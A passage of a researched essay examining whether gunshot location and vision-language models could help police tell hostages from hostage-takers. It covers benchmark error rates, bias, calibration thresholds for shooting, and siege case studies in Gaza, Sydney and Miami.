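distance = *t* / (1/*c* − 1/*v*)

If a bullet averages 850 metres a second, a gap of 0.35 seconds means the rifle is about 200 metres away. The bullet's speed is usually an estimate, and if the bullet was actually 10 percent slower, the same gap would mean about 218 metres.

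*Technical Report of the Video Event Reconstruction and Analysis (VERA) System* (2019) applies the same idea to bystanders' phone videos. Each video gives an estimate of the shooter's distance, and a pair of videos can also give a direction. The shooter is most likely where the estimates overlap. Repeating the calculation for later shots can show whether he has moved.

City systems generally locate a shooter from the muzzle blast alone. If the blast reaches one microphone a hundredth of a second before another, the shooter is 3.4 metres closer to the first, which places him somewhere on a curve. More microphones give more curves, and he should be where they cross. Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues (2021), in *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment*, analysed live-fire tests of ShotSpotter in Pittsburgh. When six or more sensors contributed, the best method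 placed 96 percent of shots within 15 metres of their true location. All of the researchers worked for the company that makes ShotSpotter.

*A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization* (Wang, Mukhopadhyay and Alouini, 2026) describes a cheaper system built to catch poachers in wildlife reserves. Each unit uses six microphones to estimate the direction of a shot, and a central computer combines the directions into a position. The average error was below 6.5 metres over 25,000 square metres, and below 15 metres over the largest area, about 49,000 square metres. But the tests used recordings played through a loudspeaker, so they involved no supersonic bullet. In a street, buildings on both sides would also add echoes.

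Recognising a gunshot was harder than locating one. The system scored 0.70 for recognition on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

These errors are small enough to help police facing a row of forty windows, but too large to aim a shot by. If the windows are three metres apart, an error of up to 15 metres either way leaves up to eleven possible windows on each floor. Calhoun and colleagues got their best results by treating the problem as two-dimensional, which gives a position on the map but not the floor. Still, the estimate would let police clear the right street and point a narrow-view camera at a dozen windows instead of the whole block.

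Microphones also locate a shooter only at the moment of the shot. In Dallas, Micah Johnson fired from a second-floor window, but police later cornered him in a hallway. Even if microphones had located the window exactly, officers sent there would have found that he had already left.

Suppose the microphones correctly identify the window the shots came from, and half a minute later a camera shows a woman standing there. She could be the sniper, a resident who came to see what the noise was, or someone the sniper is holding at gunpoint.

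## Whether a machine can tell a hostage from a hostage-taker

To tell whether a woman at a window is the sniper, a person or a machine needs evidence of what the people at the scene are doing to each other and what they did before anyone was watching. Knowing whether she has a rifle would help police, but it would not be enough on its own.

### When the weapon misleads

Captors have sometimes made hostages look like captors. In September 1971, prisoners at Attica in New York State took guards hostage and dressed many of them in inmates' clothes. When police and prison officers stormed the yard four days later, their gunfire killed ten hostages and 29 prisoners. Clothing was only part of the problem, because the police and officers were also shooting through tear gas into a crowd.

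Captors have also hidden among their captives. In May 1980 British special forces stormed the Iranian embassy in London and killed five of the six gunmen holding hostages there. The sixth, Fowzi Nejad, mixed in with the hostages, and soldiers took him out to the garden with everyone else before a hostage identified him.

The best-known case of a captive with a gun is that of Patricia Hearst, whom an armed group called the Symbionese Liberation Army kidnapped in February 1974. Ten weeks later, security cameras filmed her carrying a carbine during a bank robbery in San Francisco. She said her captors had forced her, but a jury convicted her in 1976. President Clinton pardoned her in 2001. The film clearly showed the gun, but people could still disagree about whether she was a robber or a hostage.

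Police have also killed people who were on their side. In March 2016 a gunman opened fire on a police station in Prince George's County, Maryland. Jacai Colson, a detective in plain clothes, fired back, and another officer mistook him for an attacker and killed him. In Arvada, Colorado, in June 2021, Johnny Hurley used his own pistol to shoot a man who had just murdered a policeman. Hurley then picked up the man's rifle, and an officer who arrived moments later shot him dead. Both Colson and Hurley were holding guns, so a detector that correctly flagged the weapon would have reinforced the officers' mistakes.

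Some designers have nevertheless inferred a person's role from whether they have a weapon. *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) describes a remote-controlled robot whose software draws a red box around anyone with a gun and displays the probability that the person is a terrorist. It classes people without guns as civilians. The software would have labelled Colson and Hurley as probable terrorists, and it would label an attacker who hid his gun as a civilian.

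Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* that most people protected by the law of war wear no red cross or other emblem, so a machine would have to recognise them by their condition, such as being wounded, unarmed or surrendering. This is a better starting point, but one of their proposals is to fit every portable weapon with a radio tag and treat anyone without a tag as protected. The waiter's gun would then give off the same kind of signal as the gunman's, and a gunman with an untagged, home-made weapon would be treated as protected.

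### What gives a role away

The gunman in the café probably stands where he can see the door, with captives between himself and the windows. He keeps looking round at them and giving orders, while the captives look at him or at the floor and obey. A passer-by may have seen him walk in with the shotgun, and a captive who gets out can describe him.

Tracking software can already record where people stand and when each one moves, at least until two of them cross paths. Other software can estimate which way a head is turned, but general-purpose models still get directions wrong. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested 25 models on things that people grasp at a glance. Mistakes about which way something was facing caused 42 percent of the models' failures to predict what would happen next in a scene.

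Speech may be more useful than gaze if police have a microphone in the room. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke, 2026), two people chose clips that a security operator ought to look at, and they relied on sound or speech in 86 and 94 percent of the clips they chose. The researchers also used software to transcribe speech and mark threats. At first they counted giving orders as a threat, and the software marked 715 lines, many of them ordinary commands in film dialogue. It marked 129 after they limited the definition to threats of violence. The narrower definition was sensible for their purpose, but it might discard the gunman's order to the waiter to stay at the window, which is the best evidence of who is in charge.

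Models can also estimate who has power over whom. *PIVOTS-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) had models watch videos of people talking and rate each relationship on six five-point scales, including how unequal the power was and how hostile the people were. On power, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the reference rating 65 percent of the time in one set of videos and 74 percent in another, where random guessing would score 20 percent. GPT-5 had also drafted the reference ratings, which the researchers then corrected, so its scores may be inflated. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used to draft the ratings, scored 61 and 69 percent.

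These results are encouraging, with some caveats. A small model that did badly on most of the scales still scored 72 percent on power in the second set, which suggests that the same answer was often correct there. Removing the audio lowered another model's score on power from 47 to 30 percent in the first set, but by only three points in the second. Nobody in these videos was trying to hide who was in charge, as an accomplice among the hostages would.

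Machines could probably help most by reconstructing what happened earlier. If the café's security camera was running when the gunman came in, software could search the recording and track him from the door onward. This would work only if the software never confused him with someone else and no accomplice had come in earlier posing as a customer.

Language models can also compare what released captives told the police with the video, but the words may override the pictures. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of women playing football on a beach while men play volleyball. Asked to complete a sentence about what the women are playing, a model may answer "volleyball" because the wording makes that likely. In cases where four small open models made this kind of mistake, they had usually recognised the right activity and who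 was doing it, but they correctly rejected the misleading alternative only 16 to 30 percent of the time. If a frightened captive wrongly told police that the man at the window was one of the attackers, a model might repeat her claim despite what the camera showed.

She might also be lying. *DeceptionX* (2026), which presents a system trained to detect deception, describes general-purpose models as still limited in their ability to recognise it in video.

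### Who did what to whom

There appears to be no public test of whether software can tell hostages from hostage-takers. The closest tests use street fights, robberies and everyday social scenes.

Software is now good at recognising violence in video clips, but working out who is attacking whom is much harder. Mokhtari and colleagues tested their violence-detection systems on 799 clips, mostly from films, and the best had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.968 out of 1.

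In *A³Bench*, Baker, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on that question in November 2026. They collected 2,683 clips, averaging under six seconds, from social media and two collections of violent footage. For each clip, they labelled the attacker, the victim and any bystanders, identifying each person by clothing. The models answered multiple-choice questions with four to eight options. Some questions asked for a single fact, such as the role of the person in the dark jacket, while the hardest asked who did what to whom.

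The best model answered 47 percent of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.1 answered 41 percent. People answered 83.5 percent correctly, though that figure comes from only 170 answers. The models' average accuracy fell from 44 percent on the simplest questions to 27 percent on the hardest.

The models classed 37 percent of victims and 32 percent of bystanders as attackers, which is the most worrying kind of error for police. Baker and colleagues suggest that the models treat being close to the violence, or easy to notice, as a sign of guilt. If so, a hostage with a gun to her head, who would be both, could be mistaken for an attacker.

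If software made this mistake with 37 percent of the 20 captives in the café, it would flag about seven of them as hostage-takers. Even if it also flagged the gunman, only about one flag in eight would be right. The comparison is rough, because the victims in the clips were usually in a fight, and software that knew there was only one gunman could compare everybody and choose one person. Telling the models to work out the direction of the attack and each person's role before answering raised the average score of six models from 42.5 to 45.3 percent.

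Most of these models are small, and GPT-5.1 is no longer close to the state of the art. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues tested much stronger models on 522 questions about images and videos. The questions include why a person stops running after a bus, what people intend and who holds authority. The best model, GPT-6-astra, answered 53.6 percent correctly, compared with 93.1 percent for people. On the questions about social understanding, it scored 46 percent and people scored 89 percent.

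Models are improving quickly on this test. GPT-5.6-sol scored 27 percent on the social questions and GPT-6.1-sol scored 36 percent, so models could soon match people. The human score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only questions whose answers their reviewers unanimously accepted and discarded about 85 percent of those they had written. In a real siege, experienced officers may well disagree about what they see.

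### Seeing what is usually there

Vision-language models also sometimes describe what a picture of a given kind normally contains instead of what it shows, and this weakness matters for the waiter.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) measured this with pairs of images, one normal and one in which an editing program had changed the number of some feature, for instance by giving a rabbit four ears. Across 16 models, accuracy dropped from 91.6 percent on the normal images to 49.5 percent on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5 percent. In 77 percent of their errors, the models gave the usual number. Sonnet 5, from the AI company Anthropic, did best on the normal images but got only 47.5 percent of the altered ones right.

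The models could partly detect the features they miscounted. When the researchers blurred everything except the feature to be counted, accuracy rose by about four points, which suggests that recognising the animal had led the models to recall a number instead of counting. Warning the models that some images were altered helped by about the same amount, as did letting four of them reason before answering.

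Other tests found the same failure. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 counted correctly in 93 percent of original images but only 15 percent of altered ones, and nearly all its errors matched the expected answer. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) had found that five leading models scored 100 percent on familiar images but averaged 17 percent on altered ones.

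None of these tests involved guns, but a model with the same tendency would probably classify the waiter as an attacker, because the person holding the gun in such a picture usually is one. Alzahrani and colleagues also found that models gave the usual number more often when a feature was missing than when one was added. If this carries over to weapons, software might still report a gun in the gunman's hand after he has put it on the table.

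The wording of a model's instructions can also cause errors. Mokhtari and colleagues asked a model to describe clips and to mention weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries only if they appeared. In 91 percent of cases the model ended by stating that none were visible, even when it had just described a gun. A police officer who read only the last line of such a report would have had no warning of the gun. Neutral instructions largely fixed this.

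### Judging people by their faces

A model that lacks evidence of what someone has done may judge them by their appearance instead. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed eight models 1,505 photographs of faces and asked, among other things, whether the person posed a security threat, looked like a criminal, or gave police any reason to use force. Nobody can answer these questions from a face alone, so the correct answer was "cannot tell".

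On the nine legal questions, the models averaged 60 percent. GPT-5.2 did best with 86 percent, and Llama 3.2 scored 7 percent. Qwen3-VL scored 46 percent, although a model of the same family and size did best in the test by Baker and colleagues. A model that is relatively good at finding the attacker in a fight can evidently still see threats without evidence.

The gaps between racial groups, sexes and ages on the legal questions were small, at about one to two percentage points on average, but a small gap can still be a large relative difference. Khazaie and colleagues note that one model gave unfavourable answers on health questions for 0.9 percent of Black faces and 0.1 percent of Asian ones, a ninefold difference in risk despite a gap of less than one percentage point.

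Other evidence on racial bias is mixed. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested how urgently eleven language models rated emergency calls with and without the information that the suspect was a Black man. In three of the five scenarios this made no clear difference, and in the other two the effects went in opposite directions. The audit used only text, so it cannot rule out bias in judging a face on camera.

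In a siege, a plausible explanation for a biased judgement could be worse than the judgement alone. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a model that mistook a picture of an African man for a mugshot and used this to justify labelling him a criminal. A commander who read that explanation might treat the supposed mugshot as independent evidence. Refusing direct questions does not fully protect against bias. *VisBias* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that older models which refused some direct questions about people still chose different words when describing members of different groups.

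Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *VIGNETTE*, showed three small models pairs of people side by side and asked which of them was struggling with a task. The answer depended partly on who the other person was. A system that compares captives with each other might similarly rate one as more or less suspicious depending on who was sitting next to her.

People have such biases too, including when they decide whether to shoot, so the fair comparison is with officers looking at the same pictures.

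### Why the training data are scarce

Hostage-takings are rare, and police have good reasons to keep the footage private. A useful recording would also need a reliable label for each person, which may take an investigation or, as with Hearst, a trial.

Public video collections leave out hostage-taking. The 14 categories tested in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025) include robbery, assault, arrest and shooting, but not hostage-taking. The collection that Mokhtari and colleagues used has six kinds of violence, none of which is hostage-taking. It labels a film scene in which a man points a gun at a guard as normal, although under the researchers' own rules an operator should look at it.

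Films contain plenty of hostage scenes, but software trained on them could learn to rely on cues that real footage lacks. Directors want the audience to recognise the villain, so they may give the villain the best lighting, the close-ups and the menacing music. Software that relied on those cues could fail on silent footage from a camera near the ceiling.

Artificial pictures have the opposite problem, because the most useful ones are unusual. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that only 110 of 302 images made for a counting test were usable. Some of the others were ambiguous or of poor quality, but the low rate is also consistent with image generators tending to produce familiar arrangements. A request for an armed hostage and an unarmed captor might often produce the reverse, and a careless label would then teach the software the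 mistake it was supposed to avoid.

Police exercises are probably the best source of footage. The organisers know everyone's role and can repeatedly stage an armed hostage or a hidden accomplice. But the volunteers know that nobody will die, so they don't behave like people in a real incident. Every exercise also includes an attacker, so software trained on the footage might learn to always identify one. Exercises would be more useful for testing than for training, especially if officers judged the same footage so that researchers could compare their answers with the software's.

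### How sure is sure enough

Suppose software reports a probability *p* that the figure at the window is the hostage-taker. A simple calculation gives a first estimate of how high *p* should be before a marksman fires.

Let *C* be the number of innocent lives that police expect to lose if they shoot the wrong person. Let *B* be the number they expect to save by firing now instead of waiting, if the target really is the threat. Firing saves *pB* lives on average and costs (1 − *p*)*C*, so it does better than waiting only if:

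*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

If shooting the wrong person takes one life, *C* = 1. If waiting would lead to an innocent person's death in one case out of five, *B* = 0.2, and the marksman needs to be more than 83 percent sure. If it would do so in one case out of 20, *B* = 0.05, and he needs to be more than 95 percent sure.

The required certainty therefore depends on what happens if police wait. When negotiations are going well, *B* may be close to zero, and almost no degree of certainty justifies a shot. No degree of certainty is enough if shooting even the right man is more dangerous than waiting, for example because the shot might set off a bomb. *C* can also be more than one, since the real gunman might start killing people once police have shot the waiter. If *B* is 0.2, raising *C* from 1 to 1.5 raises the required certainty from 83 to 88 percent.

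The calculation works only if the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the people it rates as 97 percent likely to be hostage-takers, about 97 in 100 should be hostage-takers. Engineers call such a system well calibrated.

In 100 incidents where the software reports 97 percent and *B* is 0.2, firing every time would save about 19 innocent lives and take three if the reported figure is accurate. If the software is right only 80 percent of the time, firing would save 16 and take 20. Police would then do better to wait every time, but the software would still report 97 percent.

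There is reason for caution about current models, because Mokhtari and colleagues found that their models' scores cluster near 0 and 1 and so differ little between clear and doubtful cases. Khazaie and colleagues asked legal questions that reveal a related failure, since a model that labels a face as threatening does so with more certainty than the evidence supports. People also judge their own certainty imperfectly, but in the test by Guo and colleagues they were right 94 percent of the time when they felt sure and 86 percent when they didn't.

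Good calibration is also not enough, because well-calibrated software may still be unable to tell hostage-takers from captives. Suppose that out of 100 armed people in past sieges, 95 were hostage-takers and five were captives forced to hold a gun. Software that gave every armed person a 95 percent probability of being a hostage-taker would be perfectly calibrated. But it would exceed the 83 percent threshold every time, and all five captives would die. Testers therefore need to check the difficult cases separately.

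Testing this takes more data than anyone seems to have. To be reasonably sure that software is right more than 95 percent of the time on armed hostages and hidden captors, testers would need at least 59 independent scenes of that kind without a single mistake. Software that is right exactly 95 percent of the time would get 59 in a row right about once in 20 attempts. For 99 percent, testers would need about 300 scenes without a mistake.

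### Why the law asks for more

The sum would permit shootings that the law forbids. If a captive will certainly die unless police fire, *B* and *C* are both 1, and the threshold is only 50 percent. A marksman could then shoot someone who was almost as likely to be a hostage as a hostage-taker.

The sum also gives no weight to the gunman's own life. Suppose he falls asleep with the shotgun on his lap, and commanders see a one-in-five chance that someone will be killed if the siege continues. With 99 percent certainty about who he is, the sum favours shooting him. But under the Havana principles, police may kill intentionally only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Officers might be able to arrest a sleeping man, but the sum leaves out that option and every other alternative to firing or waiting.

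Courts may reject this kind of arithmetic when innocent lives are on both sides. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state could not sacrifice the innocent passengers, even if they had little time left to live. Shooting the waiter by mistake would be different, because nobody would intend to kill a hostage. But a government that approved a machine knowing it would kill five captives in every hundred shots would have some difficulty arguing that it had not foreseen those deaths.

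Police also need reasons specific to the person in front of them. In the cases from Cyprus, the European Court of Human Rights did not accept that carrying a suspected weapon was enough. The 95 percent rate of hostage-takers among armed people in past sieges is relevant evidence, but it applies equally to the gunman and the waiter. An officer who heard the gunman order the waiter to pick up the gun would have evidence about the waiter himself.

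## How often trained people shoot the wrong person

A machine that shot five in every hundred armed captives would be much worse than officers who shot one, but better than officers who shot ten. Nobody knows the actual rate for officers, and the closest thing to a measurement comes from a video game. Hostage-takings are rare and differ widely, and police seldom record when an officer almost fired at the wrong person.

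### Shoot or don't shoot

In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues had American students play a game that showed photographs of places such as parks and railway stations. Without warning, a young man appeared in the scene, holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone or a wallet. The student had to press "shoot" or "don't shoot" before time ran out. Each game included 80 of these pictures. Half of the men were armed, and both the armed and unarmed groups were half Black and half white.

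With 850 milliseconds to decide, 40 students shot about 7 percent of the unarmed men and failed to shoot about 3 percent of the armed ones. Another group of players, given 630 milliseconds, made more of both errors, shooting about 14 percent of the unarmed men and failing to shoot about 10 percent of the armed ones.

The figures for the faster game leave out six pictures that unusually many players got wrong. In one of them, more than 90 percent of players shot an unarmed man. Each of the six had a misleading detail, such as a stripe on a man's shorts that could be mistaken for a gun. A second officer would be little help with a picture like that, because nearly everyone makes the same mistake.

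The scoring also encouraged players to shoot. They gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one, but lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for sparing an armed one. If *p* is the probability that the object is a gun, shooting earns 30*p* − 20 points on average and holding fire earns 5 − 45*p*. A player who wanted the highest score should therefore have shot whenever *p* was above one-third. Correll and colleagues chose these values to roughly imitate the dangers an officer faces. A marksman outside the café might need to be more than 83 percent sure. With equally good eyesight, he should then shoot fewer unarmed people than the students did, but also hold fire on more armed ones.

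The target's race affected both kinds of error. In the faster game, players shot 16 percent of unarmed Black men and 12 percent of unarmed white men. They failed to shoot 7 percent of armed Black men and 12 percent of armed white men.

To explain the difference, the researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how much evidence they require. Each picture gives the player some impression of threat, and he shoots if that impression is above his threshold. The standard formulas are:

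sensitivity = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Players told guns from other objects about equally well whether the man was white (sensitivity 2.47) or Black (2.48), but they needed less evidence to shoot a Black man (threshold −0.24) than a white man (0.03).

Players' awareness of a cultural stereotype of Black people as violent predicted the size of this bias, but their personal prejudice did not. In a further experiment, Black and white players were equally biased. A machine could plausibly reduce this bias, because engineers can set the same threat-score threshold for everybody, but that would not be enough if the software gave Black men higher scores.

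These players had no police training. *Across the Thin Blue Line* (Park and Judd, 2007) compared police officers with members of the public. The officers were faster and more accurate. Both groups showed racial bias in how quickly they responded, but only the public set a lower threshold for shooting Black men. Training therefore seems to improve the final decision without removing the bias in speed. The researchers' studies included 270 officers from 15 states and 187 civilians, according to the Chicago Reporter.

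Later findings were mixed. Sadler, Correll and colleagues included more ethnic groups in *The World Is Not Black and White* and again found that the response times of both students and officers were biased against Black men. PoliceOne, an American trade site for police, concluded from the research that training removes bias in the laboratory but that threat or danger brings it back. In 2016, Lois James and colleagues at Washington State University tested officers with life-size videos and modified handguns. These officers, however, were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones.

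Police records from 2010 to 2017 again suggest racial bias. They include people who survived being shot, and Black people who were shot were more likely than others to survive. One explanation is that officers shot Black people in less dangerous situations, where they had less reason to keep firing. If so, counting only deaths underestimates the bias.

These results don't measure how often officers would recognise an armed hostage. In the game, the correct response to anyone holding a gun is to shoot, so a player who shot the waiter in the café would gain ten points.

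### Where the bullets go

An officer who chooses the right person may still hit somebody else. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reviewed shootings by New York police between 1998 and 2006. About 18 percent of police bullets hit their target in gunfights, and about 30 percent did when nobody fired back. If each shot had an independent 18 percent chance of hitting, an officer would need 12 shots for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit, and about ten of them would miss.

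A hit rate measures aim, not judgement. In February 1999, four New York officers looking for a rape suspect fired 41 shots at Amadou Diallo, an unarmed man who had reached into his pocket in the doorway of his apartment building. Correll and colleagues report that 19 of the shots hit him, a rate of 46 percent, which is far higher than usual.

Most of these bullets come from pistols that officers fire in a hurry. A marksman with a rifle, a steady rest and time to aim should do much better. A machine's steadier aim would therefore give it a large advantage over a frightened patrol officer but a smaller one over a marksman.

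Individual cases cannot give an error rate either, since inquiries usually begin because somebody has died. But they can show whether the mistake happened because people failed to see something, expected the wrong thing, did not pass on what they knew, or had poor orders.

### Three hostages in Gaza

On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, shot dead three Israeli hostages who had escaped from Hamas. Yotam Haim, Samer Talalka and Alon Shamriz had taken off their shirts, and one of them was carrying a white cloth on a stick.

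The army had already come across several signs of them. The official account, the IDF's *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023), describes how soldiers interpreted each one:

- **A note.** On 10 December soldiers found a note with "Help" in Hebrew at a tunnel exit, next to a Hamas member's identity card. They thought it was meant to lure them into an ambush.
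- **Shouts.** On the same day, soldiers raiding a building heard people inside shouting "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew. They suspected a trick, and engineers thought the building was rigged with explosives. The soldiers withdrew and directed helicopter and tank fire at it. The captors died, and the hostages probably fled afterwards.
- **Signs on a building.** On 14 December a drone filmed the words "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" 200 metres from where the men would die. Nearby were blue barrels like those that often marked booby traps in the district, so the army suspected another trap.

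The captors had shot an army dog during the raid, and the camera it carried had also recorded the hostages calling for help. Soldiers did not recover the camera until after the three men were dead.

In the Israeli news site Ynetnews's account of the shooting, a marksman saw three figures about 40 yards away in an area that was off-limits to civilians, where soldiers immediately suspected anyone they saw. He fired and killed two of them. The Times of Israel's *Initial IDF probe* (2023) reports that he believed the three were luring soldiers into a trap, and that he shouted "terrorists!" to the other soldiers.

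The third man ran away, and commanders ordered their soldiers to hold fire. About 15 minutes later, the battalion commander heard him shouting for help in Hebrew, gave the order again and called to him to come out. When he did, two soldiers who had not heard the order over the noise of a tank shot him dead.

Poor visibility explains only part of this. Leaves and branches partly blocked the marksman's view, but army footage shows the men standing with the white flag for 20 to 30 seconds. Ynetnews reported that the marksman later said he had seen a flag but that nobody was waving it. A better camera might have shown him more, but it would have helped only if he believed what he saw.

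Soldiers' expectations mattered more. Fabian (2023), in *IDF didn't consider hostages could be walking around warzone*, reports that the army had not considered that hostages might be free in a combat zone. Soldiers had good reason to fear tricks because they had encountered them before. If militants are as likely as real hostages to call for help in Hebrew, a single cry is no evidence either way. But "3 hostages" written on a wall and, a day later, three unarmed men with a white flag 200 metres away are much better explained by real hostages than by separate tricks.

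Nobody made that connection, partly because of poor communication. Commanders knew there were probably hostages in Shejaiya but did not tell the soldiers at the front. Photographs of the signs reached the division, which dismissed them. Some soldiers were also wearing earplugs.

Commanders had not told soldiers what to do if they met hostages outside a planned rescue. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, concluded that the deaths were preventable and that the soldiers had acted without malice. The men were not moving threateningly, so the soldiers should have confirmed who they were before firing.

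A machine could probably have helped most with communication. Software that put every report on a shared map could have warned the marksman's unit that three hostages might be nearby. Speech recognition could have flagged the Hebrew picked up by the dog's camera if the camera had sent its sound back live. A robot could also have let the men approach it without risking a soldier's life.

But software would easily reproduce the soldiers' expectations. If analysts had marked the building with the signs as a booby trap, the map would have shown three suspicious figures near a booby trap. A weapon programmed to treat anyone in the area as an enemy would also have fired at them. Having machines report and people decide can also fail. The drone's camera captured the words on the signs correctly, but people decided they were false.

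### The Lindt café

On the morning of 15 December 2014, Man Haron Monis took 18 people hostage with a shotgun in the Lindt café in Sydney and claimed to have a bomb. Police never shot at a hostage by mistake, but their bullets killed one. In *Inquest into the deaths arising from the Lindt Café siege* (2017), the State Coroner of New South Wales examined why police marksmen never fired at Monis, although they watched the café from three positions.

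Before Monis killed anyone, the marksmen had one possible chance to shoot him, between about 7.38 and 7.48 p.m. They could see part of the back and side of a head through a window, but they weren't certain it was his. A flag covered most of the window, so hostages could have been right beside or behind him. The marksmen were also behind toughened glass, and breaking it before a shot could have alerted him. The coroner found their decision not to fire "entirely reasonable".

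The marksmen also believed they had no legal authority to shoot, because Monis was not an imminent danger. The coroner considered this view too restrictive, given the shotgun, the suspected bomb, the threats and Monis's refusal to negotiate. But he did not criticise them, since their careers and even their liberty could depend on whether a court later agreed with them.

Meanwhile, the negotiations were making no progress. Monis made his demands through the hostages, and the negotiators had no system for checking their progress. They told commanders that the talks were progressing, and the commanders did not press them for proof. Police also did not keep his demands in a record that everyone could easily consult.

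One of Monis's demands was that police switch off the lights in Martin Place, the square outside. The coroner thought police could easily have done this and asked for something in return, but nobody pursued it until after midnight, and the delay made Monis angrier. Hostages also made eight unanswered calls to a number that should have connected them to a negotiator. Four of them came between 12.30 and 1.00 a.m., probably while all the negotiators were in a handover briefing.

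A consultant psychiatrist advised that Monis was "grandstanding", and towards the end commanders heard that he was settling for the night. They were also reassured because he had not yet hurt anyone. The coroner found that the commanders underestimated the danger, partly because they relied too heavily on the psychiatrist and did not test what they were told about the mood in the café.

Police had a plan to storm the café at a time they chose. Experts told the inquest that this was less risky than an emergency assault, but commanders never approved the plan. The coroner thought they should have approved it, but he accepted that not carrying it out was reasonable given the poor advice they received.

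Soon after 2 a.m. a group of hostages escaped and Monis fired a shot, but police waited. At 2.13 a.m. he killed the café's manager, Tori Johnson, and police went in. They shot Monis dead, but fragments of their bullets also killed a hostage, Katrina Dawson. The officers were shooting at the right man, so recognising him better would not have saved her. The coroner recommended that police consider alternative ammunition.

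The New Daily (2017) reports that he blamed Monis alone for the deaths and said that even a perfect police response might not have saved more hostages. His criticisms are therefore reasons to think that police could have improved the odds, but not proof that a different decision would have saved Johnson or Dawson.

A hidden camera or a microphone with good sound might have helped police tell who was behind the flag, and the coroner recommended a review of surveillance equipment. Preventing the missed calls required much simpler technology, such as a phone that kept ringing until somebody answered. Software could also have listed each demand and how long it had gone unanswered.

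The mistaken belief that Monis was calming down would have been harder to correct. A program that summarised the negotiators' reports would have repeated that the talks were progressing, perhaps more persuasively. Commanders would still have had to weigh the danger of waiting against the danger that an assault would make him set off a bomb.

### The delivery van in Florida

On 5 December 2019, Lamar Alexander and Ronnie Hill robbed a jewellery shop in Coral Gables, near Miami. They then hijacked a UPS delivery van with its driver, Frank Ordonez, still inside. Police chased them for more than an hour, until the van got stuck in rush-hour traffic at a junction in Miramar. In the gunfight that followed, both robbers, Ordonez and a motorist named Rick Cutshaw died.

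The Miami Herald's *3 Miami-Dade police officers cleared in UPS truck shootout, judge rules* reports that state investigators counted up to 219 rounds fired by 20 officers. They traced five bullets from Ordonez's body, two to Richard Santiesteban's gun and one each to the guns of Jose Mateo, Leslie Lee and Rodolfo Mirabal. The one bullet recovered from Cutshaw's body also came from Mirabal's gun.

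Local 10's *Court hears conflicting testimony in deadly 2019 UPS truck shootout in Miramar* (2025) reports that bullets hit the van 72 times. If that count is complete and officers fired all 219 rounds, about two-thirds of the bullets they fired at a junction full of drivers missed the van.

Officers outside could not easily see where Ordonez was in relation to the robbers. But the ballistics cannot show whether anyone mistook him for a robber or fired into the van knowing he might be in the line of fire. Only mistaking him for a robber would be a failure to tell a hostage from a hostage-taker.

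Expectation played a smaller part than in Gaza, because the officers were right to expect gunfire. The robbers had already shot at police several times, and one witness told state investigators that the first shots at the junction came from the van, according to WSVN, a Miami television station. Other witnesses disagreed about who fired first.

There are stronger signs of trouble with communication and command. At 5.23 p.m. dispatchers told all units not to approach the van. Twelve minutes later, WSVN reports, units were told that traffic had boxed it in and that they should go to the junction and stop the traffic there. Within moments someone on the radio was warning of crossfire. Sergeant Samantha Machado defended the officers' actions but testified, according to WSVN, that she had never trained for anything on that scale.

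A small drone beside the van might have shown officers where Ordonez was, and a commander could have used its pictures to decide who, if anyone, had a safe shot. Tracking software might also have warned officers that other motorists were in their line of fire. But the robbers were shooting, so the police may have had only seconds to use any of this. Twenty robots ordered to fire at the source of the gunfire would have repeated the officers' mistake, because Ordonez was in the van it came from.

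A grand jury indicted the four officers for manslaughter in June 2024. WLRN (2025) reports that Judge Ernest Kollra dismissed the charge against Mateo in September 2025 under Florida's "stand your ground" law, which protects people who use deadly force in self-defence. On 23 March 2026, Kollra ruled that the other three were also immune because they had reasonably believed they faced an imminent threat.

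The Broward State Attorney's Office (2026) responded that the immunity should not apply to the deaths of bystanders who posed no danger to the officers. Its appeal in Mateo's case was already pending, and it planned to appeal the other three rulings. Unless an appeals court reverses Kollra, no jury will decide whether the shootings were criminal.

The case also shows how poor the human record of a shooting can be. Local 10's *'Stand your ground' hearing held for officer charged* (2026) reports that Lee swore he had never fired his gun, although state evidence showed that he had. An officer might honestly forget firing during a gunfight. Investigators had to work out who had hit whom from bullets, witness statements and video from 54 officers' body cameras. An armed robot could record the time and direction of every shot and what its sensors detected just before it.

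## What negotiation achieves and why it depends on people

Most sieges end through negotiation, which spares police from having to shoot and so from the risk of shooting the wrong person. Negotiation also gives police time to learn who is inside and which of them are dangerous.

### From Munich to Brooklyn

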